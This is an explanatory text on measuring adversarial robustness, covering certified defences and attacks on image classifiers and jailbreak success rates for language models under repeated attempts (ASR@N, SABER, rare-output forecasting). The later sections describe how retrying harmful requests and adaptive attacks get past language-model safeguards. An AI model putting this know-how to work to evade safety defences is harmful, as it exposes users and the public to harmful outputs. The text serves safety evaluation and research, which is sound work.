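In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs. The formula is still the best possible, because Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. The accuracies in the table, though, depend on how well the base network recognises noisy images. Vision models have become much better at handling corrupted images since 2019, so the same procedure should achieve higher certified accuracies with a current model.

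### PROVEN

Smoothing draws random samples to obtain a worst-case guarantee. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) does the reverse, using a worst-case verifier to bound the failure rate under noise without sampling. Some verifiers compute a linear function that stays below the margin for every perturbation within the radius. They then usually check whether this function is positive even for the worst perturbation. *PROVEN* instead calculates the probability that it is positive for a random perturbation.

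In the worst case for the earlier toy model with 900 pixels and a margin of 112, every pixel lowers the margin by 1. This leaves 112 − 900 = −788, so a verifier cannot certify robustness at this radius. If the changes are instead random, independent and zero on average, a standard inequality shows that the probability that they add up to −112 or less is at most exp(−112²/1,800), about 0.1%.

With an allowed failure rate of 0.01%, PROVEN could certify larger radii than the worst-case verifier on networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, by up to 78.9% for small networks and up to 32.8% for large ones. These increases are modest compared with the gap between random and chosen perturbations, which is a factor of seven in the toy model at the same failure rate. A likely reason is that the linear function must stay below the margin for every perturbation within the radius, so the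 bound it gives becomes looser as the radius grows.

### CLEVER

Another way to estimate the distance to the nearest failure is to measure how steeply the margin can fall. Suppose a road sign has a margin of 1.7, and the margin never changes by more than 3.4 per unit of distance anywhere near the image. Then no perturbation shorter than 1.7/3.4 = 0.5 can make the model fail. In general, the safe radius is at least

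m(x) / L

where L is the steepest slope, meaning the largest norm of the margin's gradient in a ball around the image. If the result is larger than the ball, the guarantee extends only to the edge of the ball.

Finding L exactly is too hard for a large network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) estimate it from random samples and call the resulting score CLEVER. The method computes the gradient at batches of random points in the ball and records the largest slope in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima, a choice suggested by extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which CLEVER uses as its estimate of L. One later experiment used 200 batches of 1,024 points, or about 205,000 gradients, for each image and target label.

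CLEVER is attractive because it doesn't depend on any particular attack. It estimates the distance within which no failure exists, whereas an attack can show only that a failure exists at some distance, and a better attack might find a closer one.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample is a network that first rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. The rounding hardly changes the images, so an attacker can fool the network about as easily as before. But the output now changes in steps, and its slope is zero almost everywhere. Every random sample will land on a flat part, so CLEVER treats the margin as constant and gives the network the highest possible score.

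CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, but Goodfellow points out that a function with very steep ramps in place of the jumps satisfies the theory. If the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will still almost certainly miss them. He adds that computers round all numbers, so such steps can arise by accident, and CLEVER does not detect them.

Researchers call this problem gradient masking, because the gradients hide how sensitive the model is. It was common at the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of the defences at one leading conference relied on it.

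*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replies that the score is intended for testers who know how the network works. Such a tester can see the rounding step and ignore it when computing the gradients, since the rounded image is nearly the same as the original. The paper tests this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a 121-layer network. For the most likely wrong label, the average score was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 when the network first reduced each colour from 8 bits to 3. Compressing the images as JPEG files, which also masks gradients, gave 0.115. Neither method raised the score, and all three values were below 0.206, the average length of the perturbations that a strong attack needed against the unprotected network.

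The reply works for masking that the tester knows about, but Goodfellow had already conceded that case and was worried about masking that nobody notices. The reply also doesn't address his more basic point, that samples can miss the steepest slope. If the steepest slope near the road sign is 3.4 but the estimate from the samples is 1.7, CLEVER reports a safe radius of 1.0, twice what the true slope guarantees. As with rare-event sampling, missing a small region can make the model look safer than it is.

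Even when CLEVER's estimate is correct, it can leave a wide range of possible distances. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the average score for the least likely label was 0.057, while the attack needed an average perturbation of 0.310, so the nearest failure could be anywhere in between.

An ordinary noise test can help detect gradient masking, because it doesn't use gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A defence that claims to resist small attacks but doesn't improve accuracy in noise therefore deserves suspicion. It may still have value, though, since the adversarially trained digit network would have failed the same check.

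## How is the failure rate under attack measured?

Testers measure how often a model fails under attack by attacking it themselves. For each test image, they search for a perturbation within the radius that makes the model fail, and they count the images on which the search succeeds. A successful search proves that the model isn't robust on that image, but an unsuccessful one doesn't prove that it is, because the search may have missed a perturbation that works.

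Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on adversarial robustness. If a model still classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly under attack, it is robust on at most 600 of them, and a better attack might leave only 300. Testing more images reduces the sampling error but doesn't uncover the failures that the attack misses.

Researchers report attack results as an attack success rate (ASR) or as robust accuracy. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, define the ASR as the share of correctly classified images on which the attack succeeds. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly under attack. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly and an attack succeeds on 360 of those 900, the ASR is 40% (360/900) and the robust accuracy is 54% (540/1,000).

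### Following the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, moves every pixel by the full radius ε in its harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇L(x, y) )

L is the loss for the correct label y, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels.

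A linear model with three input pixels and a margin of 10 gives a simple example. Brightening a pixel by one step changes the margin by +3 for the first pixel, −2 for the second and +1 for the third. With a radius of 2, FGSM darkens the first and third pixels by two steps and brightens the second by two. The margin drops to 10 − 6 − 4 − 2 = −2, so the model fails. With a radius of 1, the margin drops only to 4, so the attack is unsuccessful. Because the model is linear, no perturbation within that radius can lower the margin further, so in this special case the unsuccessful attack proves robustness.

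In a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δ(t+1) = Π( δ(t) + α · sign( ∇L(x + δ(t), y) ) )

Here δ(t) is the perturbation after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π brings the perturbation back within the radius if a step takes it outside. Under the maximum norm, it cuts any pixel change larger than ε down to ε.

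### How the settings change the result

A model whose input is a single pixel shows why the step size and the number of steps matter. Suppose the margin falls from 1 to −1 as the pixel brightens by two units, then rises by 1 for each further unit, and the radius is 8 units. FGSM moves to +8, where the margin is 5, and finds no failure. PGD with α = 2 finds one on its first step. With α = 8, PGD alternates between 0 and 8 and never finds a failure. With α = 0.01, it needs just over 100 steps, so a tester who stops after 20 will record the model as robust.

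A search can also get stuck where every small step weakens the attack, even though a failure exists elsewhere within the radius. Testers therefore restart the search from random points. If each start has a 30% chance of leading to a failure, a single run will usually miss it, but at least one of ten runs will find it 97% of the time.

The choice of loss also affects whether PGD finds adversarial examples. Suppose a developer multiplies all of a network's scores by 100. No label changes, so every adversarial example still works. But the "20" sign with a margin of 1.7 now has a margin of 170, and its usual cross-entropy loss is about 10⁻⁷⁴. That is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use, so the computer rounds the loss and its gradient to zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point. A loss that divides one difference between scores by another avoids this problem because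 the factor of 100 cancels.

Real networks give different results under different attacks. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The network's robust accuracy was 57.37% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, 51.56% under 50-step PGD, and 49.12% under Auto-PGD, an improved version of PGD that was run with two different losses. The gap was larger in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), where one network scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

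The same study includes a network trained only on FGSM examples of radius 8/255. It correctly classified 84.89% of clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Like the one-pixel model above, it had probably learned to withstand FGSM's single long step but not a search that takes shorter steps.

The radius usually has the largest effect. Amini and colleagues attacked two ResNet-18 networks with Auto-PGD at a series of radii.

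| Radius | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 94.36% | 84.59% |
| 1/255 | 49.09% | 81.10% |
| 2/255 | 4.86% | 77.72% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.88% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.12% |

Both networks have a robust accuracy of 49% in this table, but at radii that differ by a factor of eight. At a radius of 16/255, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell to 11.97%.

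Attacks also keep improving, so published figures can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces an attack that may change only a few pixels (20 to 100 on ImageNet photographs). With the same budget of 10,000 iterations, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 to 13.9 percentage points more than Sparse-RS, an earlier attack.

### Gradient masking

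Multiplying the scores by 100 is a simple form of gradient masking, because it makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing any failures. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways in which defences do this, and a way around each:

- A defence may include a step without a usable gradient, such as rounding the pixels. The attacker runs the network as usual but replaces this step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. With rounding, the attacker can simply ignore the step.
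- A defence may alter each input at random, so that the gradient differs from run to run. The attacker averages it over many runs.
- A defence may pass the input through a very long chain of computations, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, for which the gradient is well behaved.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried these techniques on nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to be robust against an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. When each of the seven was used on its own, accuracy fell to 0% for four of them and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy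 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031.

Athalye and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Developers then began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but often did so poorly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences from leading conferences, even though the developers had tried to test them adaptively. Developers have less reason than outsiders to keep looking for a weakness once their first attacks have failed.

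*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five signs that an attack is failing because of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the network's internals succeed more often than attacks with full access.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation don't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds failures that gradient attacks miss.
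- A larger radius doesn't lead to more successes.

The third sign is easy to check. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker with a radius of 0.5 in the maximum norm can turn every image into the same plain grey. The model gives this grey image a single label, which is correct for only 10% of CIFAR-10 images. A robust accuracy above 10% at this radius therefore proves that the attack is too weak. However, masking is still possible when all five signs are absent.

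Evaluations of language models have had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks and reached an attack success rate above 90% for most of them, although the original evaluations had reported rates near zero for most.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and their results depend on who runs them. Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard test that is the same for everyone. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four components:

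1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which accepts any wrong label.
2. Auto-PGD with a loss based on a ratio of score differences, which aims at specific wrong labels.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary to a specific wrong label.
4. Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and has no settings for the tester to tune. Auto-PGD starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, and the other settings are fixed in advance. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, so AutoAttack is at least as strong as its best component on every image.

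*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that gradient masking is unlikely to inflate AutoAttack results, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. This is true of severe masking. But Square Attack was eight points weaker than Auto-PGD on the ResNet-18 above, so masking could still add several points to a defence's measured robust accuracy before Square Attack revealed it.

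Nearly all ordinary networks score close to zero under AutoAttack, so it is of little use for comparing them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) therefore used a weaker combination of FGSM and PGD to compare image classifiers. This can rank the models, but it overstates their robustness.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It cites a large study in which AutoAttack gave lower accuracies than almost all of the original publications had reported. RobustBench restricts which kinds of model may enter, because a fixed set of attacks can't test every defence properly. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and displays the lowest accuracy found for each model.

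*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on the site in July 2026. The table gives the most robust model in each category, along with the clean accuracy of the best model without robust training.

| Images | Norm and radius | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | maximum, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
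| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | maximum, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | maximum, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models, so the best results listed there may not be the best achievable today.

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that adds a filter before each activation function of an adversarially trained network. If a value inside the network is close to its average over the training images, the filter replaces it with that average, so an attacker can no longer exploit small variations around it. On CIFAR-10, adding the filter raised the previous leader's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%.

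Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the filter masks gradients, since the output doesn't respond to small changes in a value that the filter has replaced. They therefore ran two further tests on the ResNet-18. Under Square Attack, the filter raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%, so the improvement is not limited to gradient attacks. They also designed an adaptive attack that avoids changes the filter would block. Accuracy under this attack was 53.56%, slightly lower than the 53.89% under ordinary PGD but higher than the 51.56% without the filter.

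These tests support the method but don't rule out masking. The adaptive attack still computes its gradients through the filter, whereas the standard remedy is to compute them as if the filter did nothing. Amini and colleagues also ran the attack only on the small network, not on the leading models. Even if masking explained the whole gain, the leading CIFAR-10 figure would fall by only about 1.6 points.

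Some of the remaining failures may not be the model's fault. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which presents the earlier 73.71% model, also showed people the altered images that the model misclassified, and they failed to classify many of them too. A perturbation of 8/255 can therefore change some of these tiny photographs so much that even people can't classify them, so a robust accuracy of 100% at this radius is not a sensible goal.

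Robust accuracy is also an average, so it doesn't describe the most vulnerable inputs. To study such cases, Jung and Szyller selected 1% of the training images that appeared to be close to the decision boundary, replaced each label with the most likely wrong one, and trained a network adversarially. They then looked for perturbations of up to 8/255 that would bring back the original label. The attack succeeded on 91.10% of the planted images that the network had learned to mislabel, compared with an ordinary attack success rate of 36.82%. This shows how far a small group can be from the average, but the 91% is not a failure rate for real inputs. The mislabelling makes the case artificial, since the original label fits the image better.

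### Proofs give the opposite limit

Formal verification provides a lower limit to go with the upper limit from attacks. Every image with a proof of robustness counts towards the true value, and every image with a successful attack counts against it:

share of images with a proof ≤ adversarial robustness ≤ accuracy under attack

For the images in between, the attack found no failure and the verifier found no proof. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that verification is still often infeasible within a reasonable computing time, so this group can be large.

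The size of the gap depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compared two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. They trained one adversarially and the other to imitate it while keeping its own outputs easy to verify.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Share with a proof |
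|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| For verification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The second network's adversarial robustness is between 35.84% and 36.69%. The first network's could be almost anywhere below 42%, so it is unknown which of the two is more robust. The second network's narrower range comes with a loss of almost 20 points of clean accuracy.

The "about 0%" is a rough estimate. Melis and colleagues tried to verify only ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and verified none. If those ten were a random sample, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of images that can be verified within that limit would be 26%.

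A low proved share can also result from a weak verifier. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network for which the share of robust images was at most 65.0%. An older verifier proved robustness for 47.5% of the images and the new one for 54.5%, which narrowed the gap from 17.5 points to 10.5 without any change to the network. The proved share also depends on how well the verifier matches the network's training. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), one verifier certified 42% of images for one network and 88% for another with the same architecture that was trained using the verifier's kind of approximation. Large networks are also harder to verify. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) reports that the bounds from a widely used verifier became extremely loose on the largest CIFAR-10 model in the paper.

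### How to read a reported figure

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluations in 2019, which recommends adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and a check that each attack has converged. A reader can use these questions to judge a published result:

- What are the norm, the radius and the brightness scale?
- Does the figure cover all test images or only those that the model classified correctly before the attack? An ASR of 40% can mean a robust accuracy of 54%, as in the example above, or of 30% if the model is right on only half of the clean images.
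- Did the attack have to produce one particular wrong label? This is harder than producing any wrong label, so it makes the model look more robust.
- Does accuracy keep falling with more steps or restarts? If so, the attack had not converged, and the true value is lower.
- Did the testers run all of AutoAttack? *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a reduced version on a quarter of the CIFAR test images, and its figures came out about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench.
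- Are there any signs of gradient masking, and has someone other than the developers tried an adaptive attack?
- How many images did the testers use? With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the sampling error alone is about three points either way at 95% confidence.
- Is there a proved lower limit? If not, the figure says only how robust the model could be at most.

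## How is robustness estimated for language models that can be attacked many times?

An image classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time, so testing a perturbation once is enough. A language model usually draws each word, or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution, so it may refuse a harmful request once and answer it the next time. At temperature zero, the setting that should remove this randomness, the model should always choose the most probable word, but commercial services can still give varying answers. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero. The exact-match rate between answers was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

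Success is also harder to recognise. A computer can check whether a label has changed, but deciding whether a page of text is harmful takes a judge, usually another language model. An attacker whose first attempt fails can also automate thousands more.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of retrying by putting 313 undisguised harmful requests to five open models. The table gives the share of requests that led to a harmful answer.

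| Model | One answer at temperature zero | At least one of 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge error may explain part of the increase. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, it has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 10,000 harmless answers. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made such errors less often than that, at least on this model's answers.

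### ASR@1 and ASR@N

Because retrying matters so much, an attack success rate needs to state how many attempts the attacker gets. ASR@1 is the expected share of requests on which a single attempt succeeds. ASR@N is the expected share on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If each attempt on request i succeeds independently with probability θ(i), then

ASR@N = the average of 1 − (1 − θ(i))ᴺ over all requests

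ASR@1 is the average of θ(i), and that average isn't enough to determine ASR@N. Suppose ASR@1 is 20%. If one request in five always succeeds and the others never do, ASR@10 is also 20%. If every request succeeds on 20% of attempts, ASR@10 is 89%.

### Predicting ASR@N with SABER

Measuring ASR@1,000 directly on 159 requests can take 159,000 attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, introduced a method called SABER that predicts it from about 100 attempts per request. They assume that θ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to

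θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1)

and its mean is α/(α + β). Here α and β are shape parameters, so α no longer stands for an error probability. When α is below 1, the curve rises steeply towards θ = 0, which means that many requests hardly ever succeed.

SABER has three steps:

1. Attack each request n times and count the successes, k.
2. Find the α and β that make the observed counts most probable.
3. Calculate ASR@N from α and β.

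For the second step, the probability of k successes in n attempts on a randomly chosen request is

P(k) = (n choose k) · B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the area under a Beta curve equal to 1. Software multiplies these probabilities over all requests and searches for the α and β with the highest product. Fitting the counts directly is better than fitting a curve to the shares k/n, because no successes in ten attempts doesn't mean that θ is zero.

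The third step needs the probability that N attempts on a request all fail, which is (1 − θ)ᴺ, averaged over the Beta distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − θ)ᴺ just replaces β with β + N, so the average is a ratio of two beta functions:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

When N is large, this is close to a power law:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts multiplies the share of requests that have never succeeded by 10^(−α).

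When α = 0.4 and β = 4, C is 1.69. The next table compares the resulting rates with those for requests that are all equally vulnerable.

| Attempts | ASR@N with α = 0.4, β = 4 | ASR@N if every request has the same θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |

The Beta figures rise more slowly because some requests are very hard to exploit. In this distribution, 30% of requests have θ below 1%, and 12% have θ below 0.1%.

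Feng and colleagues' preferred version starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only α from the fit:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

In the example, ASR@100 is 73.6%, so the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.264 × 0.1^0.4 = 89.5%. A simpler method that takes k/n as each request's true θ would predict only about 74%, because it treats the 26% of requests with no success in the first 100 attempts as impossible to exploit.

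### How accurate is SABER?

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to obtain reliable reference values, then predicted ASR@1,000 from 100 of those attempts. The error averaged 1.66 percentage points across the 12 combinations, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.

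Nine of the 12 predictions were too low and two were too high. The largest error was a prediction of 82.5% when the true value was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating.

The experiments also show that the ranking of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted distributions imply an ASR@1 of about 27% for one attack and 15% for another. The second attack had overtaken the first by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the first. Its α was 0.37, so with ten times as many attempts it succeeds on 57% of the remaining requests. The first attack, with an α of 0.16, succeeds on 31% of them. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that a small α makes the risk grow slowly, although they write the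 opposite in one passage.

SABER assumes, among other things, that attempts are independent, which describes an attacker who keeps trying random variations. An adaptive attacker who learns from each failure may succeed sooner than SABER predicts, and a service that suspends suspicious accounts may stop an attacker early.

The Beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds. But if a filter blocks every attempt at 10% of the requests, ASR@N can't exceed 90%. Feng and colleagues offer a version with an extra parameter for such requests, but 100 attempts can't distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.

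The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations. This is only moderate support, because ASR@N at large N depends on the requests with the smallest θ, and 100 attempts give little information about those requests. The main test extrapolated tenfold, so the accuracy of predictions for a million attempts is unknown.

Testers who can make only a limited number of attempts don't need many per request. With about 800 attempts, Feng and colleagues had an average error of 2.98 points when they made 10 attempts on each of 80 requests, and 3.46 points when they made 20 on each of 40.

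### Success once and success every time

ASR@N is relevant when an attacker needs only one harmful answer. An attacker who wants the same attack to work reliably will care more about the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is the average of θᵏ over the requests. The two measures can differ greatly. For example, with α = 0.4, β = 4 and ten attempts, at least one attempt succeeds on 41% of the requests, but all ten succeed on only 0.02%.

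Monteuuis and colleagues propose a stricter measure, which counts an attack prompt as successful only if the judge returns a "harmful" verdict in each of k evaluations. Across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, raising k from one to ten lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. They conclude that published rates are inflated because many successes are due to chance.

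Their experiment seems to have measured how consistent the judge is, and gives little information about how reliably the attacks work. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, the ASR didn't fall at all as k increased, so the judge's randomness caused the entire drop. If the attacked model had written a new answer for each evaluation, its own randomness should have lowered the ASR as well.

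The judge's temperature can still change the ASR greatly. With ten evaluations, one attack's ASR was 86% at judge temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1. Some of the test sets contained only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict could move a result by ten percentage points. Setting the judge's temperature to zero is an easy way to make results repeatable, but the judge will then also repeat any misclassification.

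### Forecasting rare outputs

SABER extrapolates to more attempts on the same requests. A developer may also want to extrapolate to more requests, because a test might contain 1,000 while a popular model receives millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by studying how the highest θ grows with the number of requests. The paper calls θ the "elicitation probability".

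Let Q(n) be the value of θ that one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each θ to a score, −log(−log θ), and assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the standard distributions for extreme values. The logarithm of the share of requests above a given score then falls along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it, which amounts to another power law:

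−log Q(n) = c · n^(−b)

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has a θ above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a θ above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every further factor of ten, one request in 10,000 will have a θ above 0.2% (an exponent of −2.67) and one in 100,000 will have a θ above 1.7% (an exponent of −1.78). A model that looked safe in the test would then have a noticeable chance of failing on the worst request it receives in use.

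Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For most tests they calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because this takes a single run of the model and no sampling. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest θ among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

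Over all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the highest θ in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5.

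These forecasts are valid only if future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model.

The method also needs accurate values of θ, which take many samples when θ is small. Angell and colleagues need fewer samples because they use importance sampling. They adjust the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this altered version, and correct for the difference in each answer's probability under the two versions. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered version are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate of θ is then 100/(500 × 2,000), or one in 10,000.

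The estimates agreed with plain sampling on most requests, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. It could also miss harmful answers that the altered version rarely gives, just as importance sampling on images can miss a failure region.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the highest θ on unseen requests, and the predictions were close. But they had randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test part and a prediction part, so the test part probably included other rewordings of most of the "unseen" requests. Completely new requests would be harder to predict. Harmless rewording also changed θ by several orders of magnitude for some requests.

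### When the inputs are random

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a more controlled problem. They used small language models at temperature zero, so that all the randomness came from the input. They estimated how often a random input would make the model output one particular word or word fragment. The true probabilities, established by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs.

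One study compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the target output, with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. The best extrapolation method splits each activation into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It then combines the first part from each run with the second part from every run, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target output.

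Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation has potential because it can work where no search succeeds. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

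In this comparison, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, and the error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other outputs. A tester wouldn't have those probabilities, which weakens the comparison as a guide to practice.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with an error measure that stays finite at zero, and added a version of multi-level splitting that works on activations. This version had less systematic error than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method, which tends to overestimate rare probabilities, but its errors varied more from one output to another.

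Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Wu and Hilton's error measure is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Under this measure, the extrapolation method did better than splitting because its errors were mostly overestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, splitting did better on two of the three models and tied on the third.

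These results all concern single words or word fragments and models with at most four layers, so they don't show that the methods would work for harmful plans or long answers from a large model. A probability also doesn't show what the rare outputs look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) addresses that problem by comparing methods that generate probable examples of a rare behaviour.

### When can two attack success rates be compared?

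*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) are meaningless. For a comparison to be meaningful, the two ASRs must estimate comparable quantities, and the tests must measure those quantities validly. In practice, testers need to use comparable requests, count attempts in the same way and check that the judge works equally well in both tests.

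Their main example is a study that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study generated 392 answers per request with its own method and passed the most promising one to the judge, but generated only one answer per request with the rival. A request that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the difference in ASR doesn't show which method is better.

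The study had also concluded that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models and found that ASR@1 stayed near 20% for most settings, while ASR@49 rose with temperature because more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none.

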